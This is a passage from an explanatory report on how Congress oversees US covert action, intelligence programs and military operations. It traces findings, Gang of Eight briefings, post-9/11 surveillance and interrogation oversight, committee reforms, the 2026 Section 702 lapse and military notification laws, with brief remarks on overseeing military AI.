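| National Security Council staff ran the contra operation | The rules cover every government "entity," and a finding must name each significant participant |
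| Foreign governments and private donors paid for the contras | A finding must disclose third parties, and the spending ban covers money from any source |
| The CIA mined harbors under an existing program | The president must report significant changes and undertakings |

The contra campaign also shows why Congress would ban covert action aimed at Americans. A State Department office arranged for paid consultants to write pro-contra newspaper articles without disclosing their ties to the administration. Government auditors found that this broke an existing ban on covert propaganda.

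Congress did not settle the argument over timing. Section 3093 still allows the president to skip advance notice and inform the committees "in a timely fashion," without setting a deadline in days. It also sets no criminal penalty for acting without a finding.

### Does a finding restrain a president?

A signed finding at least shows who made a decision, which had been hard to establish for the operations that the Church Committee examined. Iran-Contra illustrates this, because the same small group ran both halves of it. Reagan had signed a finding for the arms sales to Iran, so he could not disown them for long. The contra operation had no finding, and he denied knowing about it. Investigators could not establish how much he knew, because North and Poindexter had shredded documents and Casey had died.

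A president's signature on a finding doesn't prove that he gave it much thought. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Reagan said he did not recall signing the finding for the November shipment. According to the encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair*, he later claimed never to have read one of the January findings.

Findings also bring lawyers into the decision. The general counsel's warning in January 1986 changed only the legal channel through which the missiles were sent. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had told Reagan that the sales would be illegal, but Reagan went ahead. Legal review probably does more to restrain officials who want to obey the law and are unsure what it allows. Even the retroactive finding suggests this, because somebody thought the CIA needed the president's signature to cover what it had already done.

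The written record of a finding is harder to destroy than it was in 1986. The president must now give a signed copy of each reported finding to the chairs of both intelligence committees, so a national security adviser could no longer destroy the record by tearing up the White House copy. This protects a finding only after the president has reported it.

None of these rules can stop a president who is determined to evade them. Reagan's directives already required written approval for covert actions, and the law required notice to Congress. The secret came out because Nicaraguan forces shot down a supply plane in October 1986 and the arms sales leaked the next month. After the harbor mining, Moynihan had said of the committees that "we cannot know what we are not told." The requirement works best when an administration expects to need Congress again, as in 1983, when the Senate committee got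 a finding rewritten.

### The military exception

A president can also legally avoid a finding if the operation counts as a traditional military activity. The statute does not define the term, so the Congressional Research Service, in a 2023 companion to its paper on covert action, takes its description from the report that accompanied the 1991 Act. Under that description, a US military commander must direct and control the activity, and it must precede and relate to hostilities that are under way or anticipated. The US role in the overall operation must be apparent, or the government must intend to acknowledge it.

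The last condition applies to the overall operation, so any single part can stay secret. Suppose Americans secretly disable a radar station in a country with which the United States is not yet at war. If the CIA does it and the government plans to deny it forever, the president needs a finding. If special operations troops do the same thing under a military commander, ahead of a campaign that the government will acknowledge, the president may not need one.

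The covert action rules similarly exempt routine support for military operations, such as logistics for an operation whose US role the government generally acknowledges. They cover support that goes beyond the routine, even when the Defense Department provides it.

The military also uses a looser category called "operational preparation of the environment." Pentagon doctrine, not statute, defines it as activities in likely areas of operation "to set conditions for mission execution." It can include close reconnaissance of a target, building infrastructure or secretly collecting intelligence. Congress has complained that the Pentagon overuses the label and so escapes oversight by the intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service warns that this kind of intelligence gathering may not come before those committees, and that the defense committees may not oversee it properly either.

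There are good reasons for some exception. Commanders could hardly fight if the president had to sign a finding for every scouting party. Some military lawyers also worry that an enemy could deny prisoner-of-war status to troops captured during a covert action. The defense committees still receive reports under separate military notification laws, though usually not in advance.

But the exception depends on who commands an operation and whether the government will acknowledge the larger campaign, not on how dangerous or politically controversial the operation might be. Using an AI system to select targets in an acknowledged war would therefore normally require no finding, however much of the decision its operators left to it.

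## What happens when only a few legislators are told?

In 1980 President Carter sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without first telling the intelligence committees, because he feared a leak. The mission failed, and the CIA's director briefed the committees afterward. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious. He suggested that future presidents tell a small group of members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know." Later that year Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces its history.

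### Eight by law, four by custom

The law does not define the "extraordinary circumstances" that let a president tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action. In 1991, House and Senate negotiators wrote that they meant operations so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that as few people as possible should know of them, in the executive branch as well as in Congress. The president must still tell the eight leaders before the action starts.

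The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees should learn of an operation, under procedures the committees would write. The committees' rules do not appear to contain such procedures.

The "Gang of Four" is an even smaller group: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Agencies usually brief them orally, mostly about sensitive ways of collecting intelligence. The practice is older than the committees and has no basis in statute or in either committee's rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. It has lasted because the committees' leaders have generally accepted it. Bayh recalled that he and Barry Goldwater kept some of these secrets to themselves and shared others with their committee.

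Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained to President George W. Bush in 2006 that members at restricted briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the committee, said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts. But the CIA did let senior committee staff into several briefings on interrogation.

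The Congressional Research Service found no statute that stops committee leaders from sharing what they hear in these briefings with their own committees. Both committees' rules give every member access to all papers the committee receives, but an oral briefing may leave no papers. The leaders probably kept the briefings to themselves because the executive branch set the terms and none of them wanted to be blamed for a leak.

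### Surveillance after September 11

On October 4, 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept certain international communications without court orders when it had reason to link one party to al-Qaeda. The agency also collected phone and email records in bulk. On October 25, White House officials and the agency's director, Michael Hayden, briefed four legislators: Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss from the House intelligence committee, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate intelligence committee.

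That same day the Senate voted 98 to 1 to pass the USA PATRIOT Act, which changed the law on court-ordered surveillance. Almost none of the senators could have known that the president had already authorized surveillance outside that law. A year later Hayden told a public hearing of both committees that the country needed to decide where to draw the line between security and liberty. At the time, 13 of the Senate committee's 15 members and 18 of the House committee's 20 did not know about the program, according to a history by Rockefeller's own aides (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014, *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*).

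Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003. After his second briefing, on July 17, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, without staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." Cheney never replied to the letter, which Rockefeller had written by hand, reportedly because officials had told him he must write it himself. Rockefeller kept a handwritten copy.

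The full Gang of Eight first heard about the program on March 10, 2004. Justice Department lawyers had decided that parts of it had no legal basis, and James Comey, the acting attorney general, had refused to certify it. The White House called an emergency meeting with Goss, Harman, Pelosi, Rockefeller, Senate committee chairman Pat Roberts, House Speaker Dennis Hastert and Senate leaders Bill Frist and Tom Daschle. It invited no one from the Justice Department, so the legislators could not question the lawyers who had objected.

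Accounts of the meeting conflict. White House counsel Alberto Gonzales said the consensus was to continue the program, but Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle denied that there was a consensus. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) did not settle the matter, because the inspectors general of five agencies who wrote it did not interview the legislators. The administration used the meeting anyway. A leaked draft by the National Security Agency's inspector general listed the legislators' support among Hayden's reasons for continuing the program the next day.

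Bush renewed the program on March 11 without the Justice Department's certification. Within days he dropped the parts its lawyers had rejected, after Comey explained the legal problems and FBI director Robert Mueller said he was considering resigning. Secrecy had delayed these objections too. Until 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel who had advised on the program. When two colleagues finally read his memos, they found that he had left out a relevant provision on wartime surveillance and inaccurately described some of what the agency was doing. The department's inspector general said the White House had undermined legal review by limiting access. Executive branch lawyers could correct the analysis once they had the documents, but the eight legislators had no comparable chance.

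The restricted briefings may also have been illegal. The law allows Gang of Eight notice only for covert action, and the program looked more like intelligence collection. *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming, 2006), a memo for Congress, concluded that if the program was collection, limiting notice to the Gang of Eight appeared inconsistent with the law. The executive branch could answer that the law tells agencies to protect sources and methods, and that committee leaders had long accepted limited briefings. But when Congress wrote that protection in 1980, it referred to withholding "certain sensitive aspects" of a program in extremely rare cases, and did not mention hiding a whole program from most of the committee.

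Officials held 17 briefings before the *New York Times* exposed the program in December 2005, and about 32 in the 13 months that followed. The full committees got their first briefing on May 17, 2006, the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given* reported. Hayden's confirmation hearing to lead the CIA began the next day, and Roberts had insisted his whole committee hear about the program first. Some Republican strategists saw another advantage in wider briefings. An unnamed Republican aide said of legislators, "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet," as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006).

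### Who knew about the interrogations?

In August 2002, after the Justice Department approved a set of harsh interrogation methods, the CIA began using them on Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda suspect. The methods included waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The agency later gave Congress a list of its briefings, *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009). Several of the people listed remembered events differently.

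| Briefing | The CIA's account | What others say |
|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2002 | Goss and Pelosi heard about methods already used on Abu Zubaydah | Pelosi says she heard only about methods the administration was considering |
| September 27, 2002 | Graham and Shelby received a similar briefing | Graham's later requests for more information went unanswered, according to Adler and colleagues |
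| February 4, 2003 | Roberts heard about the methods "in considerable detail," and Rockefeller received a separate briefing later | Adler and colleagues agree that Rockefeller was absent, but do not count a separate briefing |
| September 4, 2003 | Roberts and Rockefeller saw a slide presentation | The two staff directors listed as present do not remember it |

Pelosi's case drew the most attention. In *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009), she said she had attended only one briefing and had heard that government lawyers considered the methods legal. The Los Angeles Times' *Panetta disputes Pelosi's charge* reported that Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, insisted the agency did not make a practice of misleading Congress. But his cover letter for the CIA's list of briefings, quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Pelosi's Advisory on Abu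 Zubaydah and Torture* (2009), told the committees' leaders that they would have to judge the list's accuracy themselves. The entry for Pelosi's briefing doesn't name the methods discussed, so it cannot show whether anyone told her about waterboarding.

The CIA's records have other problems. The agency first told Graham that it had briefed him on four dates, two of them in April 2002, according to emptywheel's *The CIA's Comedy of Briefing List Errors*. The Justice Department didn't approve the methods until months after April, and the 2009 list has no briefings that early. The Senate's study of the interrogation program found that someone at the September 4, 2002 briefing had questioned whether the methods were legal. Adler and colleagues cite an internal CIA email that records the question, and write that the agency deleted the question from its official account.

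Their history is partisan, but it includes evidence unfavorable to Rockefeller. Notes from a July 2004 briefing indicate that he and Roberts generally supported the CIA's interrogation efforts, though they questioned how well the methods worked. JURIST's *Documents reveal CIA briefed lawmakers on enhanced interrogation techniques* (2010) reported that at least 68 members of Congress attended interrogation briefings between 2001 and 2007. That total makes the oversight look broader than it was, because only four members received briefings in 2002, and by early 2005 the CIA had finished most of its harsh interrogations.

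Restricted briefings also kept members of the same committee from helping each other. In June 2004 Roberts and Rockefeller received a report by the CIA's inspector general, with a secret legal opinion on specific interrogation methods attached. The CIA barred them from sharing it. In July 2005 Senator Carl Levin, another committee member, was still asking for that opinion at a hearing, unaware that the committee's leaders had already received it.

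Information could also get lost when staff changed. According to the CIA, the Democrats' staff director learned in February 2003 that the agency had videotaped interrogations. He had left the job by March 2005, when Rockefeller asked a CIA official about taping. His notes indicate that the official concealed the tapes' existence. The agency destroyed them about six months later. A written record kept by the committee might have let Rockefeller challenge the official's answer.

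### Could the recipients have objected?

Roberts was unsympathetic when Rockefeller released his letter in December 2005. He said that a senator has powerful tools and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* reported that Cheney later called the letter "a bit of a CYA letter," meaning that Rockefeller wrote it to protect himself. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who also led the House committee, said he had complained to Bush at least once and gotten a policy changed.

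Roberts had a point, since a vice chairman can do more than write one letter. He can complain to the president or his party's leaders, or try to block funding. But blocking funding takes votes. The CIA can start a covert action with money from a contingency reserve, which Congress normally refills each year. To stop that, the eight would have to persuade colleagues who did not know about the operation. Private objections work only if the president chooses to listen, and being in Bush's party may have helped Hoekstra.

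The administration could treat the briefings as a form of consent. Bush said that the legislators had been able to approve or disapprove of the surveillance program, which Rockefeller and Pelosi disputed. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in his many briefings had suggested stopping it. The law did not require the legislators' approval, and few of them could check what officials told them. Yet once the program became public, everyone who had attended a briefing had to explain why they hadn't stopped it. Briefings like these made legislators share responsibility for a program without giving them much power over it. Legislators would be in an even weaker position with an AI targeting system, because nobody can judge its error rates or the quality of its tests from a short oral briefing.

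Supporters of restricted notice argue that it protects sources and lives, and that presidents might tell nobody if they had to tell everyone. The hostage rescue only weakly supports this. Carter could have told Bayh about the rescue without telling the rest of the committee, as he did with some other secrets, but he chose not to. Before his confirmation as CIA director, Panetta said limited notice could be prudent when a leak would put lives at risk, but that he would discuss with the committees' leaders when to brief everyone else.

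These arguments are more convincing for an operation that will soon end than for a surveillance program that ran for more than five years. Hayden explained the program to 80 or 90 people soon after Bush authorized it. Those people presumably needed to know about the program to run it, but a lawyer with a security clearance could have helped Congress oversee it at little extra risk.

### The 2010 reforms

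In 2009 the House intelligence committee voted to replace the Gang of Eight rule and let the committees decide how to limit briefings. The Obama administration threatened a veto. Congress settled on the Senate's milder changes, which became law in October 2010 and now appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. A president who limits notice of a covert action must:

- give written reasons for doing so;
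- tell all members of the intelligence committees that the limited notice exists, and describe it in general terms;
- keep a record of which members received it and when;
- within 180 days, either give all committee members access or send the eight a new statement of reasons.

The record should prevent some disputes over who attended a briefing, though it need not include what officials said. Congress also required written notice of significant changes to a covert action, and made clear that the committees could request the action's legal basis. Ordinary members benefit because they now know there is something to ask about. But the general description can be vague, since it only has to be as detailed as the reasons for secrecy allow. The president can also renew the restriction every 180 days without limit, and only the eight receive his reasons.

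Outsiders can't easily tell how much the reforms changed, because the notices concern secret operations. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service still considered the record of compliance unclear. Its open questions included whether presidents had limited notice only for highly sensitive covert actions and whether they had explained their reasons.

The 2010 reforms also left out much of what had gone wrong after 2001. David Petraeus told senators before becoming CIA director in 2011 that any limited notification needed review within 180 days, but the statute requires this only for covert action, not for Gang of Four briefings on intelligence collection. The Congressional Research Service described those briefings as an accepted practice in 2023, and noted that agencies also use Gang of Eight notice for some sensitive activities that are not covert action. If an administration treated a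 program like Bush's as collection, the reforms would not require it to give written reasons for telling only a few leaders, or to review that decision within 180 days.

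## How well have the intelligence committees done their job?

The two intelligence committees are supposed to keep the agencies within the law, help them do competent work, and make sure members of Congress know what they are approving when they vote on a secret program. A committee can do well at one job and badly at another, and members disagree about which matters most. The Congressional Research Service describes some members who mainly want to give the agencies strategic direction, others who want a counterweight to the president, and others who distrust the agencies.

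Secrecy makes the committees' success hard to measure. Nobody outside the government can count the bad plans that officials dropped because they did not want to explain them to a committee. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) notes a similar problem in counterterrorism, where successes often stay secret while the press reports failures. The public record may therefore make the committees look worse than they are. But it can also make them look better, because the public does not learn what a committee has missed until somebody leaks it.

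### The 9/11 Commission's verdict

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the 2001 attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional." The commissioners had interviewed many legislators and staff from both parties and found widespread dissatisfaction. They worried mostly about competence, not abuse. They thought the committees lacked power, influence and "sustained capability," and that few members understood the technologies the agencies used. This was an expert judgment; the commission did not try to measure the committees' work.

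Congress adopted the easier recommendations, mainly in a Senate resolution of October 2004.

| What the commission recommended | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| A joint committee, or one committee in each chamber with power both to authorize and to fund intelligence | Neither |
| No term limits for members | The Senate abolished its limit, but the House still had an eight-year limit in 2018 |
| A subcommittee devoted to oversight | The Senate created one |
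| Committees of perhaps seven or nine members | The Senate went from 17 members to 15 |
| A public figure for total intelligence spending | Congress has required one since 2007 |

The first recommendation mattered most because it would have ended the split between authorizing and funding. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chair, had led the House committee when it accepted McFarlane's denials in 1985. He argued that without budget power "you do not have sufficient clout" to change an agency. The Senate resolution also called for a milder reform, a new appropriations subcommittee on intelligence. The defense subcommittee, which would have lost jurisdiction, opposed the plan, and the Senate never created the new subcommittee. The House created a panel of appropriators and intelligence committee members in 2007 but abolished it four years later.

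Opponents of a merger have some good arguments, which the Congressional Research Service sets out. A single committee would concentrate power in a few hands, and it would separate intelligence programs from the military programs they support. Congress abolished the commission's model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in 1977, partly because members thought it had a conflict of interest in both shaping atomic energy policy and overseeing the agency in charge of it.

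The split still causes trouble. At a hearing in May 2026, Jamil Jaffer, a former lawyer for the House committee, said that the committee had tried to prioritize satellite programs that the appropriators would not support. The House Intelligence Committee agreed in its review that Congress should bring the two functions closer together. The committee would gain power from that change, but the commission, which had nothing to gain, had reached the same conclusion.

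### Why members neglect intelligence

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, has looked for the cause in legislators' own incentives. She found that the intelligence committees held fewer hearings than the domestic policy committees she examined and had fewer long-serving members than the armed services committees. Hearings are a rough measure of oversight, because a staff member with a good question can learn more than senators do at a hearing. But length of service matters a great deal, because members cannot learn about intelligence from newspapers or outside experts.

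Nedal and Schramm summarize Zegart's explanation in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*. Members get little political reward for becoming experts in intelligence, and they have trouble using the budget as leverage. Zegart and Kevin Quinn add that few interest groups follow the subject. Members of intelligence committees cannot tell voters about most of their work, whereas members of armed services committees can bring home a base or a contract.

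In this account, the weak rules persist because they suit most legislators. Appropriators keep control of the money, and term limits give more members a turn on a prestigious committee. Legislators' interest in keeping these rules also helps explain why an election may not fix the problem. Zegart concluded that divided government does not greatly increase Congress's incentive or ability to oversee intelligence.

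More outside groups follow military AI than follow intelligence, including vendors, defense contractors and civil liberties groups. Their interest might give legislators more reason to learn about military AI, but it might also give them more reason to fund it, because vendors have the most money at stake.

### Does congressional attention restrain presidents?

Zegart's findings suggest that Congress has little effect on secret operations. Nedal and Schramm tested this on covert attempts to overthrow foreign governments. They collected about 1.8 million speeches given on the House and Senate floors between 1945 and 1991 and picked out those that mentioned the CIA or intelligence activities. They used software that groups texts by their vocabulary to find which of these were about overseeing intelligence. They measured Congress's attention to oversight as the share of all floor speeches in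 a year that dealt with it.

They compared this measure with the known covert regime-change operations that the United States started between 1947 and 1989. The estimated chance of a new operation against a given country in a given year was less than a third as high when attention was at its 90th percentile as when it was at its 10th. They controlled for factors such as who was president, how popular he was and whether the Soviet Union was already running an operation in the country. Divided government made no significant difference.

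Congressional attention is the same for every target country in a given year, so a dataset with many countries can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Nedal and Schramm therefore ran another model with only one observation per year, and attention still had a significant negative effect.

The study does not claim that these statistics alone prove causation. The Vietnam War could have made both legislators more suspicious and presidents less eager to intervene. The data also leave out any operation that remains secret, and floor speeches do not measure committee work. Covert operations in the data fell sharply before the reforms of the mid-1970s, so the study is better evidence that Congress can restrain a president than that the intelligence committees do.

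Nedal and Schramm look for evidence of cause in declassified records on Angola. In 1974 and 1975 President Ford and Kissinger wanted to keep a Soviet-backed movement from taking power there as Portugal withdrew. Under Hughes-Ryan they now had to brief six committees. In February 1975 Kissinger said that the administration would authorize no covert operations until it had sorted this out. In July, CIA director William Colby recommended giving the other Angolan factions money before sending arms, saying this would "keep Congress off our backs." Kissinger asked how many committees they had to brief, and replied "Incredible!" when Colby told him.

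The administration went ahead with limited aid. In December, Senator John Tunney won a ban on using defense funds for the operation, and a broader ban followed in June 1976. American support nearly stopped, but the administration relied more on allies, including South Africa and Israel, so Congress limited American involvement more than the war itself.

Officials in these records feared public exposure more than the committees' opinions. Colby worried about "leakage and scandal." Reducing the number of committees to two in 1980 made leaks less likely, but it probably also weakened the deterrent.

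### The telephone records

Congress had much less influence over the National Security Agency's (NSA's) bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The collection was part of President Bush's surveillance program until May 2006, when it was moved under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The secret surveillance court accepted that nearly all domestic calling records could be relevant, because analysts might need any of them to trace a suspect's contacts.

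The court allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 it learned that an automated alert system had been checking new records each day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The violations had gone on for more than two years. Officials had vouched for the system to the court, but the NSA later explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of how it worked.

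The intelligence and judiciary committees knew about the program. Other members could learn of it mainly by reading a short classified paper that the Justice Department wrote in December 2009, before Congress voted on renewing Section 215. They had to read it in a secure room and could not discuss it publicly. The department sent an updated paper in February 2011. The Senate committee told all senators they could read it. The House committee did not tell the rest of the House, which had just gained many new members, though the committee's leaders said they had offered briefings instead. In May 2011 the Senate renewed Section 215 by 72 to 23 and the House by 250 to 153. Many members who voted did not know how the government was using the law.

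Two Democrats on the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, tried to warn the public without revealing the secret. Wyden said in the 2011 debate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had interpreted the law, but few people could tell what he meant.

At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans." Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct his answer afterward, but he did not correct it. Other committee members at the hearing also knew about the program, but none of them corrected him in public.

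The *Guardian* published one of the court's orders on June 5, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Clapper first said that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. Later that month he wrote to the committee that the answer had been "clearly erroneous" and that he had been thinking of a different program. Prosecutors never charged him.

The committees' leaders, Dianne Feinstein in the Senate and Mike Rogers in the House, defended the program and correctly pointed out that judges and both committees had reviewed it repeatedly. But those reviews had not established whether the program was lawful or useful. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that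 Section 215 had never authorized it. Congress ended bulk collection under that section the next month.

Wyden could have asked his committee to use the Senate's procedure for releasing secrets over a president's objection, but he would almost certainly have lost the vote because most of the committee supported the program. A well-informed member who is outvoted can do little besides hint.

### The interrogation study

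The Senate committee's study of the CIA's interrogation program is the most thorough investigation either committee has made of a single program. It began after the *New York Times* revealed in December 2007 that the agency had destroyed its interrogation videotapes. Staff read the surviving cables and found that the agency had treated prisoners much more harshly than it had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

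The CIA would not send its documents to the Senate, so committee staff had to read more than six million pages in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had set up. The Republicans withdrew from the study in 2009, after the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, because they expected CIA employees to refuse interviews. The Democratic staff continued without conducting interviews, using the documents and records of interviews by others. In December 2012 the committee approved the study by 9 to 6, with one Republican in favor. It ran to more than 6,700 pages with about 38,000 footnotes, and the CIA put its own costs at more than $40 million.

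The staff identified 119 prisoners, at least 26 of whom the CIA had held wrongfully by its own standards. They concluded that the harsh methods had not been an effective way to get intelligence, and that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but disputed the conclusion about effectiveness, as did the committee's Republicans. Critics also argued that the staff should have interviewed the people involved. The lack of interviews weakens conclusions about what officials believed at the time. It matters less for the finding that the agency misinformed Congress, because the staff could compare what the CIA had told its overseers with the agency's own cables.

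The CIA and the committee then fought over the computers. Committee staff had found internal CIA documents on the network, known as the Panetta Review, that reportedly agreed with some of the staff's findings. In January 2014, CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein that the agency had searched the committee's side of the network to learn how staff got the documents. The CIA's acting general counsel, who had been a lawyer for the interrogation program and was named in the study more than 1,600 times, asked the Justice Department to investigate the committee's staff for a possible crime. In March, Feinstein said on the Senate floor that the CIA may have violated the Constitution, and Brennan publicly denied that the agency had hacked into Senate computers.

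In July the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the accusation against the staff had no factual basis. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone on either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline. Congress had given the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989 because of Iran-Contra. Without that office, there might have been only Feinstein's and Brennan's conflicting accounts of the dispute.

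The committee had voted 11 to 3 in April 2014 to seek release of the study's summary and conclusions. President Obama let the CIA take the lead in deciding what to black out, and the committee and the agency argued for months, largely over whether the summary could use pseudonyms for agency officers. The committee published about 500 pages on December 9, 2014. The full study is still secret. Richard Burr, who became chairman the next month, asked the executive branch to return its copies, which made the study hard to read even for officials who could have learned from it.

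Obama had already banned the methods by executive order in 2009. In 2015 Congress wrote into law a rule limiting interrogators across the government to the techniques in the Army's field manual. The study probably helped, since the Senate voted for the rule 78 to 21 six months after the summary appeared. This oversight came after the fact and took more than five years. Investigators examining a military AI system would also have to worry about who ran the network they used.

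### Programs that objections changed

The committees have had some success in stopping or improving secret programs. In 1983, the Senate committee got the administration to rewrite its finding on Nicaragua. Senators Wyden and Udall spent much of 2011 asking officials for evidence that the NSA's bulk collection of email records worked. By their account, the officials could not produce any, and the program ended that year. Intelligence officials cited "operational and resource reasons" for ending it, but the two senators, who could not stop the similar telephone program, seem to have helped end this one by asking a narrow question about its results.

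The committees found spending harder to control. In 2004 Rockefeller and other Democrats on the Senate committee publicly objected to a secret program that they considered wasteful. Newspapers identified it as a stealth satellite whose projected cost had grown to about $9.5 billion. The committee had voted to end the program, but the appropriators kept funding it. The director of national intelligence reportedly canceled it in 2007. The committee may well have been right about the program several years before it was canceled.

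Congress acted faster against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal data. The project was public, and civil liberties groups on the left and right attacked it. Congress restricted it in early 2003 and defunded it by name that September, but let some of the research continue for foreign intelligence through a classified part of the budget. Parts of the project reportedly moved to the NSA.

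The committees have also improved how the agencies work. In 2002 they held a joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Its staff had only about six months, because the inquiry had to finish before the next Congress changed the committees' membership (Levin Center 2022). The inquiry's first recommendation was to create a director of national intelligence with authority over the whole intelligence community. Congress created the post in 2004, although the 9/11 Commission's later report, which made the same proposal, probably did more to get the law passed. In July 2004 the Senate committee also agreed unanimously on a report that found most of the key judgments in the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons overstated or unsupported. The report was careful, but it came more than a year after the invasion.

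### The committees in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican, as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee and replaced him with Rick Crawford of Arkansas. Turner said Johnson had mentioned concerns from Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's home, while Johnson said the decision was his own. Either way, the change showed how easily a speaker can replace the committee's chairman. The committee still does some bipartisan work, and a Republican and a Democrat led the task force behind its 2026 review of the 9/11 reforms.

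The largest dispute of 2026 has been over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The provision lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Privacy advocates want officials to get a warrant before searching the collection for an American's messages. Congress gave Section 702 an expiration date, so the agencies regularly have to justify it to lawmakers.

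This time the argument over renewal became tied to a fight over who should lead the agencies. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. As of June 3, key members of the intelligence committees had not spoken with him (Bullis and Lim, *Intel committee lawmakers say they haven't spoken with Bill Pulte*, 2026). Democrats turned against renewal, and on June 5 seven Republicans joined them to block an extension (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House failed to pass a short-term extension and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The law then expired for the first time.

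Pulte took office the following week, and senators of both parties were soon worried about a reported purge of his staff, according to Roll Call's *Days into his new job, Pulte raises eyebrows in Senate* (2026). In a Bulwark opinion piece, *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, someone who helped write the 2004 intelligence law complained that Pulte was running the agencies without a confirmation hearing or meaningful oversight. The writer also blamed Trump for tying the renewal of Section 702 to an unrelated voter identification bill.

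The charge that Congress was absent is only partly fair. Legislators withheld a power that the president's agencies wanted, which is about the strongest thing they can do. But the lapse did not stop collection right away, because existing court orders let the agencies continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

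Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives. Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, has said a renewal early next year would be "very different." Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposes attaching the renewal to this year's NDAA (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden opposes any renewal this year without major reforms.

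Baratta and Sledge both give prominence to the critics, who think Himes and Warner have grown too close to the agencies they oversee. Himes and Warner may also have seen classified evidence that the Section 702 program works. Most of their colleagues cannot easily check which explanation is right, and they may have to vote on Section 702 as one provision of a very large defense bill.

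## How has Congress applied these devices to military operations?

Congress has already applied several devices from intelligence oversight to the military. The armed forces must notify specified committees of certain strikes, raids and cyberattacks, usually within 48 hours, and the most secret weapons programs have their own version of the Gang of Eight. But none of these laws requires a presidential finding, and most apply only after an operation has taken place.

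The table lists the main duties under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 and the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Congress's most recent defense policy law, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), cites none of the four Title 10 sections, so they appear to be current.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipients | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | Sending US forces into actual or imminent hostilities | 48 hours afterward | The speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore | Declared wars |
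| Section 119 (1987) | Starting a special access program, or changing its classification | 30 days before the start; normally 14 days before a change | The defense committees | The secretary can limit some details to the committees' chairs and senior minority members |
| Section 130f (2013) | Lethal or capture operations against specific individuals; operations in self-defense or in defense of partners; rescues of captives | 48 hours afterward | The defense committees | None listed, but the section covers only operations under Title 10 |
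| Section 395 (2017) | Cyber operations with a medium or high risk of, for example, detection or retaliation, against a country or terrorist group that the US is not openly fighting | 48 hours afterward | The defense committees | Covert action; training exercises with the consent of every affected country |
| Section 396 (2017) | Using an approved cyber weapon; legal reviews of cyber weapons | 48 hours after use; quarterly for the reviews | The defense committees | Same as section 395 |

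### War Powers reports

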